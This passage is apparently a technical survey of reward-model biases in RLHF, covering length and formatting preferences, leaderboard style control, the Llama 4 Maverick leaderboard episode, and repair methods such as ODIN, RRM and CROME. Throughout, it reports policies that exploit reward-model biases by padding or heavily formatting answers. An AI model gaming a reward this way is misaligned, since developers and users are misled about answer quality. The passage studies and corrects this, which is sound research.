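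The loss of accuracy is less surprising given that always picking the longer response gets 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs right, only about six points below the original reward model. Balancing made length useless as a signal during training, so the model had to rely on other features in a smaller dataset, and it evidently learned very little from them. The researchers also tracked the gap between the two responses' scores in each training pair through several rounds of training. Most gaps stayed near zero, which means that the model had learned little from those pairs. The longer response was usually the preferred one in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong.

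Balancing worked much better on Stack, where answers differ in ways that a reward model can learn. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and the panel preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62, presumably because a model can still learn to favor length through other features correlated with it.

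A different change to the data reduced the correlation without lowering accuracy. The researchers added pairs in which the chosen response had originally lost under the same prompt and the rejected response had won under a different prompt. They added a quarter as many of these pairs as the training data already held. A score that depends on the response alone tends to get them wrong, because the chosen response lost its original comparison and the rejected one won. Only a model that reads the prompt can see that the chosen response is at least on topic, so these pairs provide evidence about relevance that ordinary preference pairs lack.

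| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: accuracy / correlation with length | 61.5% / 0.72 | 70% / 0.55 | 80% / 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% / −0.13 | 61.9% / −0.09 | 73.1% / 0.62 |
| With randomly paired responses | 62.5% / 0.35 | 72.6% / 0.37 | 80% / 0.43 |

The policies benefited unevenly. On WebGPT the answers shrank from 230 to 139 tokens, and the panel split almost evenly between the two policies. On Stack the answers stayed the same length but won 58% of the time. On RLCD they grew from 94 to 112 tokens and won only 44% of the time. Even if a reward model's scores depend less on length for a fixed set of responses, the policy can still earn more reward by writing longer answers.

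### When the longer answer is better

Longer answers are often more informative, and Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be legitimate to reward. In one of their samples, the question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained why the magnet would not separate the other mixtures. Most people would prefer the second answer, even though it contains a muddled remark about a magnetic force between the two metals.

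The longer answer is harder to defend in another sample. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy wrote a paragraph that also covered the discomfort of moving, the danger of falling, the possibility that some people choose to lie still, and medical conditions.

A reward model can correctly learn that annotators prefer longer answers on average, but it then applies that average to every prompt, even though PRISM participants valued length more when the prompt was itself long. Whether annotators prefer longer answers also depends on what they are judging. Refusals are short and usually harmless, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness labels, its scores fell with length (correlation about −0.3) and PPO did not lengthen the answers.

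So a good repair should stop the reward model from giving higher scores for length itself, but still let it reward the information that longer answers tend to contain. This is difficult because a preference for length and a preference for information both appear in the data as longer answers winning.

### Two scores instead of one

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tries to do this by giving the reward model a separate place to put the preference for length. The final layer outputs two numbers instead of one, a quality score q and a length score ℓ, and training uses their sum to explain the annotators' choices:

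ranking loss = −log σ( [q + ℓ](chosen) − [q + ℓ](rejected) )

Nothing in this loss decides which output carries what, so a second term does:

length loss = | corr(q, length) | − corr(ℓ, length)

Here corr is the correlation across a batch of training responses. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when length is uncorrelated with the quality score and perfectly correlated with the length score. A third term pushes the weights of the two outputs towards being perpendicular, so that they use different features. Shrinking the quality score's weights to zero would easily satisfy the second and third terms, so the researchers fix the size of the weights. After training, they discard ℓ and train the policy on q alone.

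Unlike balancing, this method keeps every preference pair. If annotators picked a response partly because it was long, ℓ can account for that part of the choice instead of q.

The researchers tested ODIN with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on about 22,000 pairs of responses from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The volunteers had preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. With ODIN, the rank correlation between score and length fell to 0.01, from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

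*ODIN* compares policies at equal length to judge them fairly. The researchers trained many policies with different settings, had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the starting model, and plotted the results against average length. For answers of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained with ODIN beat the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model. Some of the competing runs subtracted a fixed amount of reward per token. This penalty helped, but it removes only a linear relation between reward and length, and that relation shifts as the policy changes. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies' answers, by a margin that grew with length, but the study covered only 60 prompts per comparison, and its guidelines told the students to value brevity.

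*ODIN* also shows that its method only partly removes the length bias. The ordinary reward model agreed with annotators in 86.8% of the pairs where they preferred the longer response, but in only 39.3% of those where they preferred the shorter one. With ODIN the figures were 82.4% and 45.4%. Annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the ordinary reward model picked it in about 78% and ODIN in about 73%. One possible reason is that the length loss is computed over a batch of responses to many different prompts. A score can have no correlation with length across such a batch and still favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can also overcorrect, and some newer reward models penalise length.

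### Lists, bold type and emojis

Researchers studied length first, partly because it is easy to measure. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024, final version at ACL 2025) extends the question to formatting. It first counts how often chosen and rejected responses contain a given pattern. Among nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the chosen responses contained bold type, against 4.5% of the rejected ones, and 38.8% contained lists, against 31.7%. The gaps were wider in GPT-4's verdicts on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where the figures were 42.8% and 16.8% for bold type and 61.7% and 50.0% for lists.

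These counts can't tell whether the formatting won the comparison, because stronger models may simply format more. The researchers therefore built counterfactual pairs. They had seven open models answer real prompts from Chatbot Arena, kept answers that contained a pattern, and removed the pattern to get a second version with the same content. They made 200 pairs for each pattern and counted how often a judge favoured the version that had it, with a tie counting as half a win. An indifferent judge would land near 50%, give or take about seven points of sampling error. Some of the results:

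| Judge | Bold type | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as an LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, a model trained to compare responses | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
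| Zephyr, a policy trained with DPO, used as a reward model | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

The judges differ in the formatting they reward. Most favor bold type, but GPT-4 rewards emojis and FsfairX penalizes them heavily. Retraining FsfairX to reduce other biases weakened its preference for bold type but strengthened its preference for lists, so reducing one bias can strengthen another.

The win rates near 100% also suggest that the preference is prompt-irrelevant. If a judge favours bold type in 98% of pairs drawn from many different prompts, the prompt can hardly be affecting the choice. However, every pair began with an answer in which some model had used bold type unasked, so the test leaves out prompts for which no model would do so, perhaps including the letter of condolence. The researchers also ran this test only on models, so the counts are the only evidence about people.

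Formatting can even reverse which of two answers a model prefers. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a question about the length of the shadow that a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. It preferred the one with more rigorous mathematics. When the researchers added bold type to the other solution and changed nothing else, GPT-4 preferred that one instead.

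### A bias from a few hundred pairs

To test how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference, the researchers started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, after removing samples that contained the patterns under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had bold type or a list and the rejected one was the same response without it. Finally, they trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B, an open chat model, and repeated the counterfactual test.

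| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Approximate number | Win rate of bold type | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About a hundred pairs were enough to take the reward model from no preference about lists to favouring them by more than two to one. So few were enough partly because the two responses in an added pair differ only in their formatting, which means the model can reduce its loss on that pair only by favouring the formatting. The filtered data also contained no pairs in which formatting had lost. Ordinary data would be noisier and would include some such pairs, so the experiment shows how easily a reward model can pick up a formatting preference but does not give a threshold for real datasets. The slight lean towards bold type without any biased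 pairs probably came from the Llama model itself.

Deleting formatted responses does not solve the problem either. Removing every pair with bold type or a list discarded 57% of the full dataset. The reward model became nearly indifferent to formatting, but its accuracy on the harder chat questions of the RewardBench benchmark fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Adapting ODIN's two scores, with the second tied to the number of bold words or list items, worked better. Many training batches contain no bold type, and a correlation with a column of zeros is meaningless, so the researchers sorted the pairs by whether they contained the pattern and skipped the extra loss where none did. The reward model then preferred the bold version in 50.5% of the counterfactual pairs and the list version in 53.0%, down from 89.0% and 92.5%, with accuracy close to or above that of the uncorrected model.

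### How selection and repeated training amplify it

An earlier version of *From Lists to Emojis* applies these reward models to a policy through best-of-N sampling. Llama-3-8B wrote up to 256 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on both kinds of biased pairs picked one. As N grew from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Even the reward model trained without any added pairs raised both shares.

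This is amplification, but far less than there would be if formatting alone decided the choice. Other differences between the answers evidently outweighed the formatting bonus most of the time.

Training the policy amplified the bias. In offline DPO, the researchers had the starting model write five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst answer to each prompt. Bold type and lists became more common under every reward model they tried. In iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three sets of 20,000. After training on one set, the improved policy wrote the answers for the next, which the reward model then labelled. One round on 20,000 prompts added about as much formatting as offline training on all 60,000, and after the later rounds the increase was much larger. PPO, which also keeps sampling from the current policy, ended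 with more formatting than offline DPO.

Repetition may matter because the researchers reset the reference model after each round, so the penalty for drifting was measured from the latest policy. In the earlier example of a two-to-one preference for lists, the formula for the best policy implies that one round at β = 1 doubles the odds of a list, raising the share of lists from 30% to 46%. If the reference then moves to the new policy, a second round doubles the odds again, raising the share to 63%, and a third round raises it to 77%. Three rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round with a penalty a third as strong, so developers who repeat the procedure weaken the penalty even if they leave β unchanged.

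### Style control on public leaderboards

Judges that reward length and formatting also affect the rankings developers use to compare their models. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, open models could rank higher by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to estimate what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The adjusted ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's and was harder to game with long answers.

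Chatbot Arena had the same problem with human voters. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, fitting one strength s to each model so that the strengths predict the votes as well as possible. In August 2024 its operators introduced style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The method adds terms for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

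The four z values compare the two answers by their number of tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. Each is the difference divided by the sum, (a − b)/(a + b), which the operators then normalise. Because of this division, 520 tokens against 500 counts as almost equal, while 40 against 20 counts as a large gap. The regression estimates the γ values and the models' strengths together from the votes. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the length term accounts for those wins, and the model's estimated strength is lower.

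Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold passages. Movva and colleagues found a 19-point advantage for formatted answers at equal length, but their regression measures something different. Style control also estimates each model's strength, so if strong models tend to format heavily, it attributes much of the formatting's apparent advantage to the models.

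The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. LMSYS warned that the method can't separate the effect of length from that of the quality that comes with it. A model that shows its reasoning step by step may be right more often and will also write more, so the regression may attribute some of the benefit of that reasoning to length.

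In April 2025 the operators, by then called LMArena, added emojis and tone to their analysis. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (LMArena, 2025) used a language model to sort answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After controlling for the other features, a very positive tone had a small coefficient of 0.029, and the coefficient for the number of emojis was about zero. Length still had a much larger coefficient, 0.238. Voters seem to have liked cheerful answers, which often contain emojis, without caring much about the emojis themselves.

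### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

That same month Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick. The launch text, which Willison quotes in *llama 4*, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The score put Meta in second place, but Tech Edition (2025) reported that the leaderboard version was not the one developers could download. Meta's website described the leaderboard version as optimised for conversationality.

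LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's customised Llama 4 model, with prompts, answers and votes. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025). In Meta's defence, the entry did have "Experimental" in its name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

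The drop from 2nd to 32nd place reflects every difference between the two versions, so it overstates the effect of style alone. The experimental version also lost places when LMArena controlled for length, formatting and tone, which is separate evidence that style played a part. Meta's tuning method isn't public, so it's unclear whether the company trained the model against a reward model. The result resembles what PPO did in the experiments on length, except that here the judges were the voters.

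### How rankings treat style now

Some later rankings include this adjustment from the start. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that is based on users' choices and controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still maintains a style-controlled version of its text ranking. In 2026, andreferretti complained in *Text style control is out of sync*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that a recent Gemini model was missing from the ranking's dataset. An Arena account replied that it had just updated the dataset by hand.

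Arena has used the same technique for biases unrelated to style. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left, and favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula. This kind of adjustment removes only the biases that someone has thought to add a term for.

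Arena now relies less on votes to rank models that carry out tasks. Its Agent Arena ranking, which opened in June 2026, uses evidence of how the work went, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to correct the model. Style may still affect whether users express disapproval, but a long or neatly formatted reply does less to make up for a file that doesn't work.

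## Reward models tested with the wrong prompt

The corrections for length and formatting require someone to identify the feature first. Researchers can test a reward model for prompt-irrelevance without identifying a feature, by replacing the prompt with one from another example and checking whether the gap between the two responses' scores changes.

### The same answers under another question

Mao and colleagues ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model that scored very well on the usual benchmarks. They took pairs of answers from two of its training datasets, replaced the prompts with random ones from the same data, and found that the gaps between the answers' scores stayed centred on their original values. An answer that beat its rival on a question about mortgages would still tend to beat it by about the same margin if the prompt asked for a pancake recipe.

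The result is less damning than it looks, for two reasons. Because the pairs came from the training data, the reward model may have partly memorised which response won. The test also misses any change that affects both scores equally, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* about prompt-swap tests that rely on score gaps. If two answers score 5 and 3 under their own prompt and −4 and −6 under the wrong one, the reward model has clearly responded to the mismatch, but the gap is still 2. So the test shows that the model's preference between the two answers doesn't depend on the prompt, but not that its scores don't.

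An unchanged gap can be justified. For example, a reader could rank the two blue-sky answers without seeing the question. A harder test needs cases where the right answer depends on the question.

### RAM and ROM

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built such cases by pairing prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for and the other asks the same about ROM. "Random Access Memory" is right for one and wrong for the other, and you can't tell which from the answer alone. They found these pairs automatically in four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase, by keeping prompts that a sentence-comparison model rated as similar but not equivalent.

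They then made two checks. Response consistency tests whether the right answer outscores the other prompt's answer under the same prompt. Instruction consistency tests whether an answer scores higher under its own prompt than under the similar one. Reward models they trained from LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, passed the first check 53.6% of the time and the second 49.4% of the time. Three of the researchers, voting by majority on 100 examples, reached 82.8% and 81.7%.

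A scorer that ignored the prompt would pass the first check half the time, since it would pick the same answer under both prompts and be right under one of them. The reward models did barely better than that. The second check is a less fair test because it compares scores across prompts, and training does not determine the constant offset between one prompt's scores and another's. Large arbitrary offsets would push the result towards 50% even for a reward model that matched answers to questions well.

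Some pairs also contain nearly interchangeable texts, such as two tweets reporting that the same quarterback was the first one picked in the draft, which helps explain why people failed almost a fifth of the time. Shen and colleagues tried replacing words with synonyms during training and averaging each score with those of similar training examples. Together these remedies raised the two figures only to 57.3% and 54.1%.

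More recent reward models do better when the prompt states what kind of answer the user wants. In one case from *RMGAP*, four answers all define armed robbery, and each suits a different prompt. A formal, terse answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the same answer for all four prompts and be right once. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, averaged about 70 out of 100 on the benchmark, so it evidently uses such requests. This result is compatible with the unchanged gaps in Mao and colleagues' test, because a random prompt contains no request that favours either answer.

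### Why ordinary data cannot settle the matter

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, draw the problem as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. S stands for the contextual signal, which depends on the prompt, and A for the context-free artifacts, which do not. S influences the label C, which records the winner. The graph leaves open whether A also influences C.

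Suppose that the chance of a response winning is

P(C = 1) = σ( β_S S + β_A A )

and that A and S always happen to be equal, because the better answer is always longer by a matching amount. Then the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions. The last describes annotators who care only about length and the first describes annotators who ignore it, and no amount of such data can tell them apart. This is the extreme case. In the milder one described earlier, where counting words gives the right answer 80% of the time, the other 20% of pairs still carry some information.

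Liu and colleagues aim for a reward model without the arrow from A to C. This target is slightly odd if annotators do like bold type, because then the arrow is real and the labels record it correctly. The repaired reward model would predict what annotators would have chosen had they ignored the formatting. Developers may want that prediction, but it is no longer a record of what people preferred.

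### Pairing answers with other people's questions

To separate S from A, the researchers added pairs that ordinary data lacks. For each example they drew two others at random. This gives six responses, two of them written for the prompt and four written for other prompts. Six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original, and the other 14 get labels by rule:

- In eight pairs, an on-topic response meets an off-topic one, and the on-topic response wins, even if annotators had originally rejected it.
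- In six pairs, two off-topic responses meet, and the label is a tie.

The rule for the eight pairs assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which is usually true because a language model wrote it for that prompt. Singhal and colleagues' random pairs, which were meant to counter length bias, worked in much the same way. The ties, which are newer, train the reward model to give each of two off-topic responses a 50% chance of being preferred, and therefore the same reward, even if one is longer or better formatted.

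Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs from eight sources and added fourteen pairs for each, or 9.8 million in total. Most of the added pairs would be too easy to be useful for training, so they trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the added pairs, and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs tested, for a final set of 2.4 million. The ordinary reward model was therefore already off by less than 0.2 on roughly two thirds of the tested pairs, which is more evidence that such models do use the prompt.

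On RewardBench, where a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher, the average rose from 80.61% to 84.15%:

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Hard chat | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

The biggest gain was on the hard chat questions. In many of these, the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction, so this category partly measures the skill that the added pairs teach. Performance on reasoning got worse. The researchers suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

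Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO on each reward model's choices and compared the policies on AlpacaEval-2, where GPT-4 judges each answer against a reference answer. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.46% for the ordinary policy to 52.49% for the new one. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%, while the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Most of the 19-point gain therefore comes from shorter answers that did about as well, which is an improvement if the ordinary policy's answers were padded. ODIN, which gives length its own score, produced still shorter answers and had an adjusted win rate of 48.29%.

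### Whether the added pairs remove the artifact

Liu and colleagues go further than these results and state as a proposition that a reward model trained on the original and added pairs has no causal arrow from A to C. Their proof is that such an arrow would contradict the added pairs, whose labels do not depend on artifacts. But the training set still includes the original 700,000 pairs with their original labels, and the winner is longer in about 60% of those.

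A small example shows how a reward model can satisfy all the added pairs and keep its bias. Suppose annotators prefer answers with bold type to otherwise equal plain ones by four to one, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 4, or 1.39. Let t(x, y) be 1 if response y is on topic for prompt x and 0 if not, and let b(y) be 1 if y contains bold type and 0 if not. Now take the score

r(x, y) = t(x, y) × (10 + 1.39 b(y))

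An on-topic response beats an off-topic one by at least 10, as the eight pairs require, and two off-topic responses both score 0, as the ties require. In the original pairs, bold type still wins four times out of five. This reward model would also pass the prompt-swap test, since its preference for bold type disappears under a random prompt, yet it would favour bold type in the answer to every question a user asks. In the graph, the effect of bold type has moved from A into S, which may depend on the prompt in any way.

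Real reward models may not learn something like this, because a single bonus for bold type under all prompts is simpler to learn than one that switches off when the answer is off topic. The ties would shrink a single bonus. Suppose that in four of the six ties only one of the two responses has bold type. With the original pair, that makes five pairs in which bold type could matter, and the bold response wins (0.8 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 56% of them. The best-fitting single bonus is then ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, instead of 1.39. So the ties could remove anything from none of the bias to more than four fifths of it, depending on what is easiest for the network to learn.

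The experiments suggest that RRM removes much of the bias, but perhaps not because of the ties. Liu and colleagues planted an artifact by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses. They then added the phrase to some of a policy's answers and applied best-of-N. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model. These answers were all on topic, so the test covers the case where the example above would fail. In a separate comparison, they left the ties out of training. The DPO policy's length-adjusted win rate fell from 52.49% to 51.73%, its answers were one character shorter on average, and its grade on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, rose slightly.

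The pairs of on-topic and off-topic responses must therefore account for nearly all of the improvement, possibly because of how they were filtered. The filter kept the added pairs that the ordinary reward model got wrong, which would include many where a long or polished off-topic answer had scored higher than a short on-topic one. After filtering, the chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. The pairs that taught the model to stay on topic may thus also have served as counterexamples to whatever shortcuts the first reward model had learned, without anyone having to identify those shortcuts.

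### Splitting the gap in two

Mao and colleagues wanted to avoid training on made-up pairs, which in their view interferes with the preferences people actually expressed. They use wrong prompts only as a measuring device. Their method treats each score as a sum of two parts, one that depends on the response alone (the prompt-free reward) and one that depends on the prompt and the response together (the prompt-related reward). Since only gaps between scores matter in training, the split applies to gaps:

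gap under prompt x = prompt-related gap under x + prompt-free gap

The prompt-free gap has to be the same number for every prompt. The researchers choose the number that makes the remainder favour neither response once one averages over prompts:

average over prompts of σ( gap under x − prompt-free gap ) = 1/2

Suppose a reward model scores response A above response B by 3 under one prompt and by 1 under another, and the two prompts are equally likely. The prompt-free gap is 2, because subtracting it leaves prompt-related gaps of +1 and −1, and σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27 average to 0.5. Under this split, the reward model prefers A under both prompts because of a constant lead of 2, which one prompt increases and the other reduces.

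With two equally likely prompts, the prompt-free gap is always the midpoint of the two gaps, the same as their ordinary average. The condition and the average differ when a few prompts have extreme gaps. In an example from Mao and colleagues, A scores 1,000,000 under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the others, while B scores 0 under that one prompt and 1 under the others. A leads by about 999 on average, even though B wins under 99.9% of prompts. The condition gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, a lead for B, because σ turns each gap into a probability before averaging, which limits the influence of any one prompt.

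Mao and colleagues require that the prompt-related part carry no information about which response the reward model prefers overall, and that it otherwise be as informative as possible. They prove that the condition gives the best solution under these requirements. The left-hand side falls steadily as the prompt-free gap rises, so a computer can find the gap by repeatedly halving the search interval until the left-hand side reaches 1/2.

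The harder part is deciding which prompts to average over and how to weight them. In theory, each prompt's weight is the probability that it produced these two responses. This would put almost all the weight on the real prompt, because a prompt about pancakes rarely produces a paragraph about mortgages, and the whole gap would then count as prompt-free. When the researchers can't compute these probabilities for a dataset, they give the real prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts.

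The prompt-free gap depends heavily on the choice of p. An ideal reward model might have a gap of 3 under the real prompt and 0 under every other prompt. The condition would assign it a prompt-free gap of about 0.44 with p = 0.2, 1.5 with p = 0.5, and the full 3 with p = 1. These numbers are useful for ranking pairs within a dataset, which is how Mao and colleagues use them, but they don't measure the share of a preference that ignores the prompt.

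### Training on the hard pairs first

The training method follows from the split. If a pair has a large prompt-free gap in favour of the chosen response, the reward model already gets it right without the question, and further training on that pair would mostly strengthen whatever question-independent cues the model relies on. If the gap is small or negative, the chosen response does not look better by itself, so the reward model can improve only by using the question or unlearning a bias, both of which are desirable.

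At each step, the algorithm computes the prompt-free gap for each pair in a batch, sorts the pairs into a low and a high group, and trains only on the low group. The threshold is a running average over recent batches, because the gaps change scale during training. Pairs in the high group return to the pool a limited number of times. The algorithm adds no new pairs and changes no labels.

Mao and colleagues first tested the method on two deliberately distorted versions of SHP, a preference dataset built from Reddit votes, using a small reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B. In one version, the longer response won in 80% of the pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly in pairs where the longer response had won and shrank in pairs where the shorter one had, as expected on this measure if the model prefers longer responses. With the new method, the gap stayed similar in both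 groups, and the average RewardBench score was 55.8%, compared with 50.6% under ordinary training.

The other version contained the reversed pairs described earlier, whose prompts ask for the shortest or longest possible response. Length alone predicts the winner in these pairs, so with ordinary training the reward model learned that rule and came to favour the responses that annotators had originally rejected. It scored 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for a reward model that had never seen the reversed pairs. The new method scored 51.6%, avoiding nearly all of the drop. RewardBench doesn't test whether the reward model learned to follow the requests about length.

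These small reward models perform poorly, given that random guessing would score 50%. The main experiments used larger models and 300,000 pairs from the same mixture as Liu and colleagues. For the policy experiments, the researchers trained the reward models on SHP.

| | Ordinary training | RRM | Small prompt-free gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average, from Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
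| RewardBench average, from Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| AlpacaEval-2, length-adjusted win rate, DPO | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
| AlpacaEval-2, length-adjusted win rate, best of 32 | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

The improvement over RRM on RewardBench is consistent across three runs and both base models, and it is largest in reasoning, at 0.89 against 0.82. The DPO policies hardly differ, since the 1.1-point gap is about the size of the variation between runs. Mao and colleagues trained RRM themselves, with other base models and less data, so the 0.77 here doesn't contradict the 84.15% that Liu and colleagues reported. However, Liu and colleagues never tuned RRM for this comparison.

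### How far the split can be trusted

Mao and colleagues name the additive form as their main limitation. A neural network's score isn't guaranteed to be the sum of a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, so they don't use the prompt-related part by itself as a reward. To check what happens if the form is wrong, they simulated a reward that multiplies a response's fit to the prompt by its length relative to the average, and applied the additive split to it. Most of the pairs in which the shorter response had won still had the smaller prompt-free gaps, so the method would still have trained on them first.

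The score that rewards bold type only in on-topic answers is also a product, but the split handles it less well. The score's gap is 1.39 under the real prompt and zero under the others, so when p is low, the split counts most of the gap as prompt-related. A preference for bold type in every relevant answer would then be mistaken for attention to the question.

The opposite error is to treat good qualities as faults. Mao and colleagues call a large prompt-free gap a sign of prejudice and say preferences should ideally depend only on prompt-related information. But some preferences that stay the same across prompts are desirable, such as those for clear writing and honesty, and the split does not separate a bonus for these from a bonus for emojis.

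This mistake probably does little harm here, because the method postpones pairs and doesn't relabel them. If a clear answer already beats a garbled one by a wide margin, the reward model loses little by seeing that pair less often. The ties in RRM are more aggressive, since they train the reward model to treat a clear off-topic answer and a garbled one as equally good. Neither set of experiments measured whether the reward models had become worse at recognising good prose, and RewardBench would be a poor test of this because it mostly contrasts right answers with wrong ones.

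### Changing one quality at a time

CROME, a method from Google DeepMind, tries to protect the good qualities explicitly. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and then rewrite an answer to make it better or worse on one of them while changing as little else as possible. The better answer in each pair is automatically labeled as preferred. Both answers are on topic, so the pairs teach the reward model to tell good answers from bad ones, not just relevant from irrelevant.

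A rewrite rarely changes only one thing, though. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the reward model could learn to reward length. So CROME puts both versions under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, as RRM does with its off-topic pairs. The researchers don't have to specify which superficial features they are worried about.

Pairwise reward models built on Gemma 2 9B averaged 81.22% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.54% with RRM and 87.84% with CROME. Nearly all of CROME's advantage over RRM came from safety (87.14% against 74.70%) and reasoning (94.39% against 87.27%). The two were close on the hard chat questions, and RRM was ahead with some other base models. In best-of-32 sampling judged by GPT-4, the response chosen by CROME won 45% of the time and the one chosen by RRM won 22%, with the rest tied.

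Some of this may simply reflect better data. The rewritten pairs contain a capable language model's judgement of what makes an answer safe or well reasoned, which is useful for training whether or not it removes any artifact. But a version of CROME trained on the rewritten pairs alone did worse than every version that also had ties of some sort, so the ties helped too.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties under the real question. They had the language model rewrite the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, then labelled the rewrite and the winner a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's rankings survive rewording and irrelevant additions, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. This is roughly what the bold-type example suggests, because a tie under the real question directly trains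 the reward model to give no credit for style in a relevant answer. The researchers still prefer the unrelated questions, because the language model matches the content imperfectly, which makes the tie label slightly wrong.

*DynaCF* (2026) uses the real question for measurement as well. It keeps the prompt and the rejected response fixed, rewrites the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, length, tone or stock phrases, and records how much the reward gap changes and whether the preference flips. If a chosen response leads by 2 and its plain version leads by 0.5, style accounted for three quarters of the lead. This catches the bias for bold type that a prompt swap would miss, but unlike the prompt swap, it requires someone to decide which properties count as superficial.

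### Bias that comes from the template

In the pairs discussed so far, the two responses differed in some feature. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, describes a bias that can arise when both responses share the feature. Suppose every prompt in the training data asks for a particular format and both responses use it. A request for a technical article gets two technical articles, and a request for an advertisement gets two advertisements, so no pair compares an article with an advertisement.

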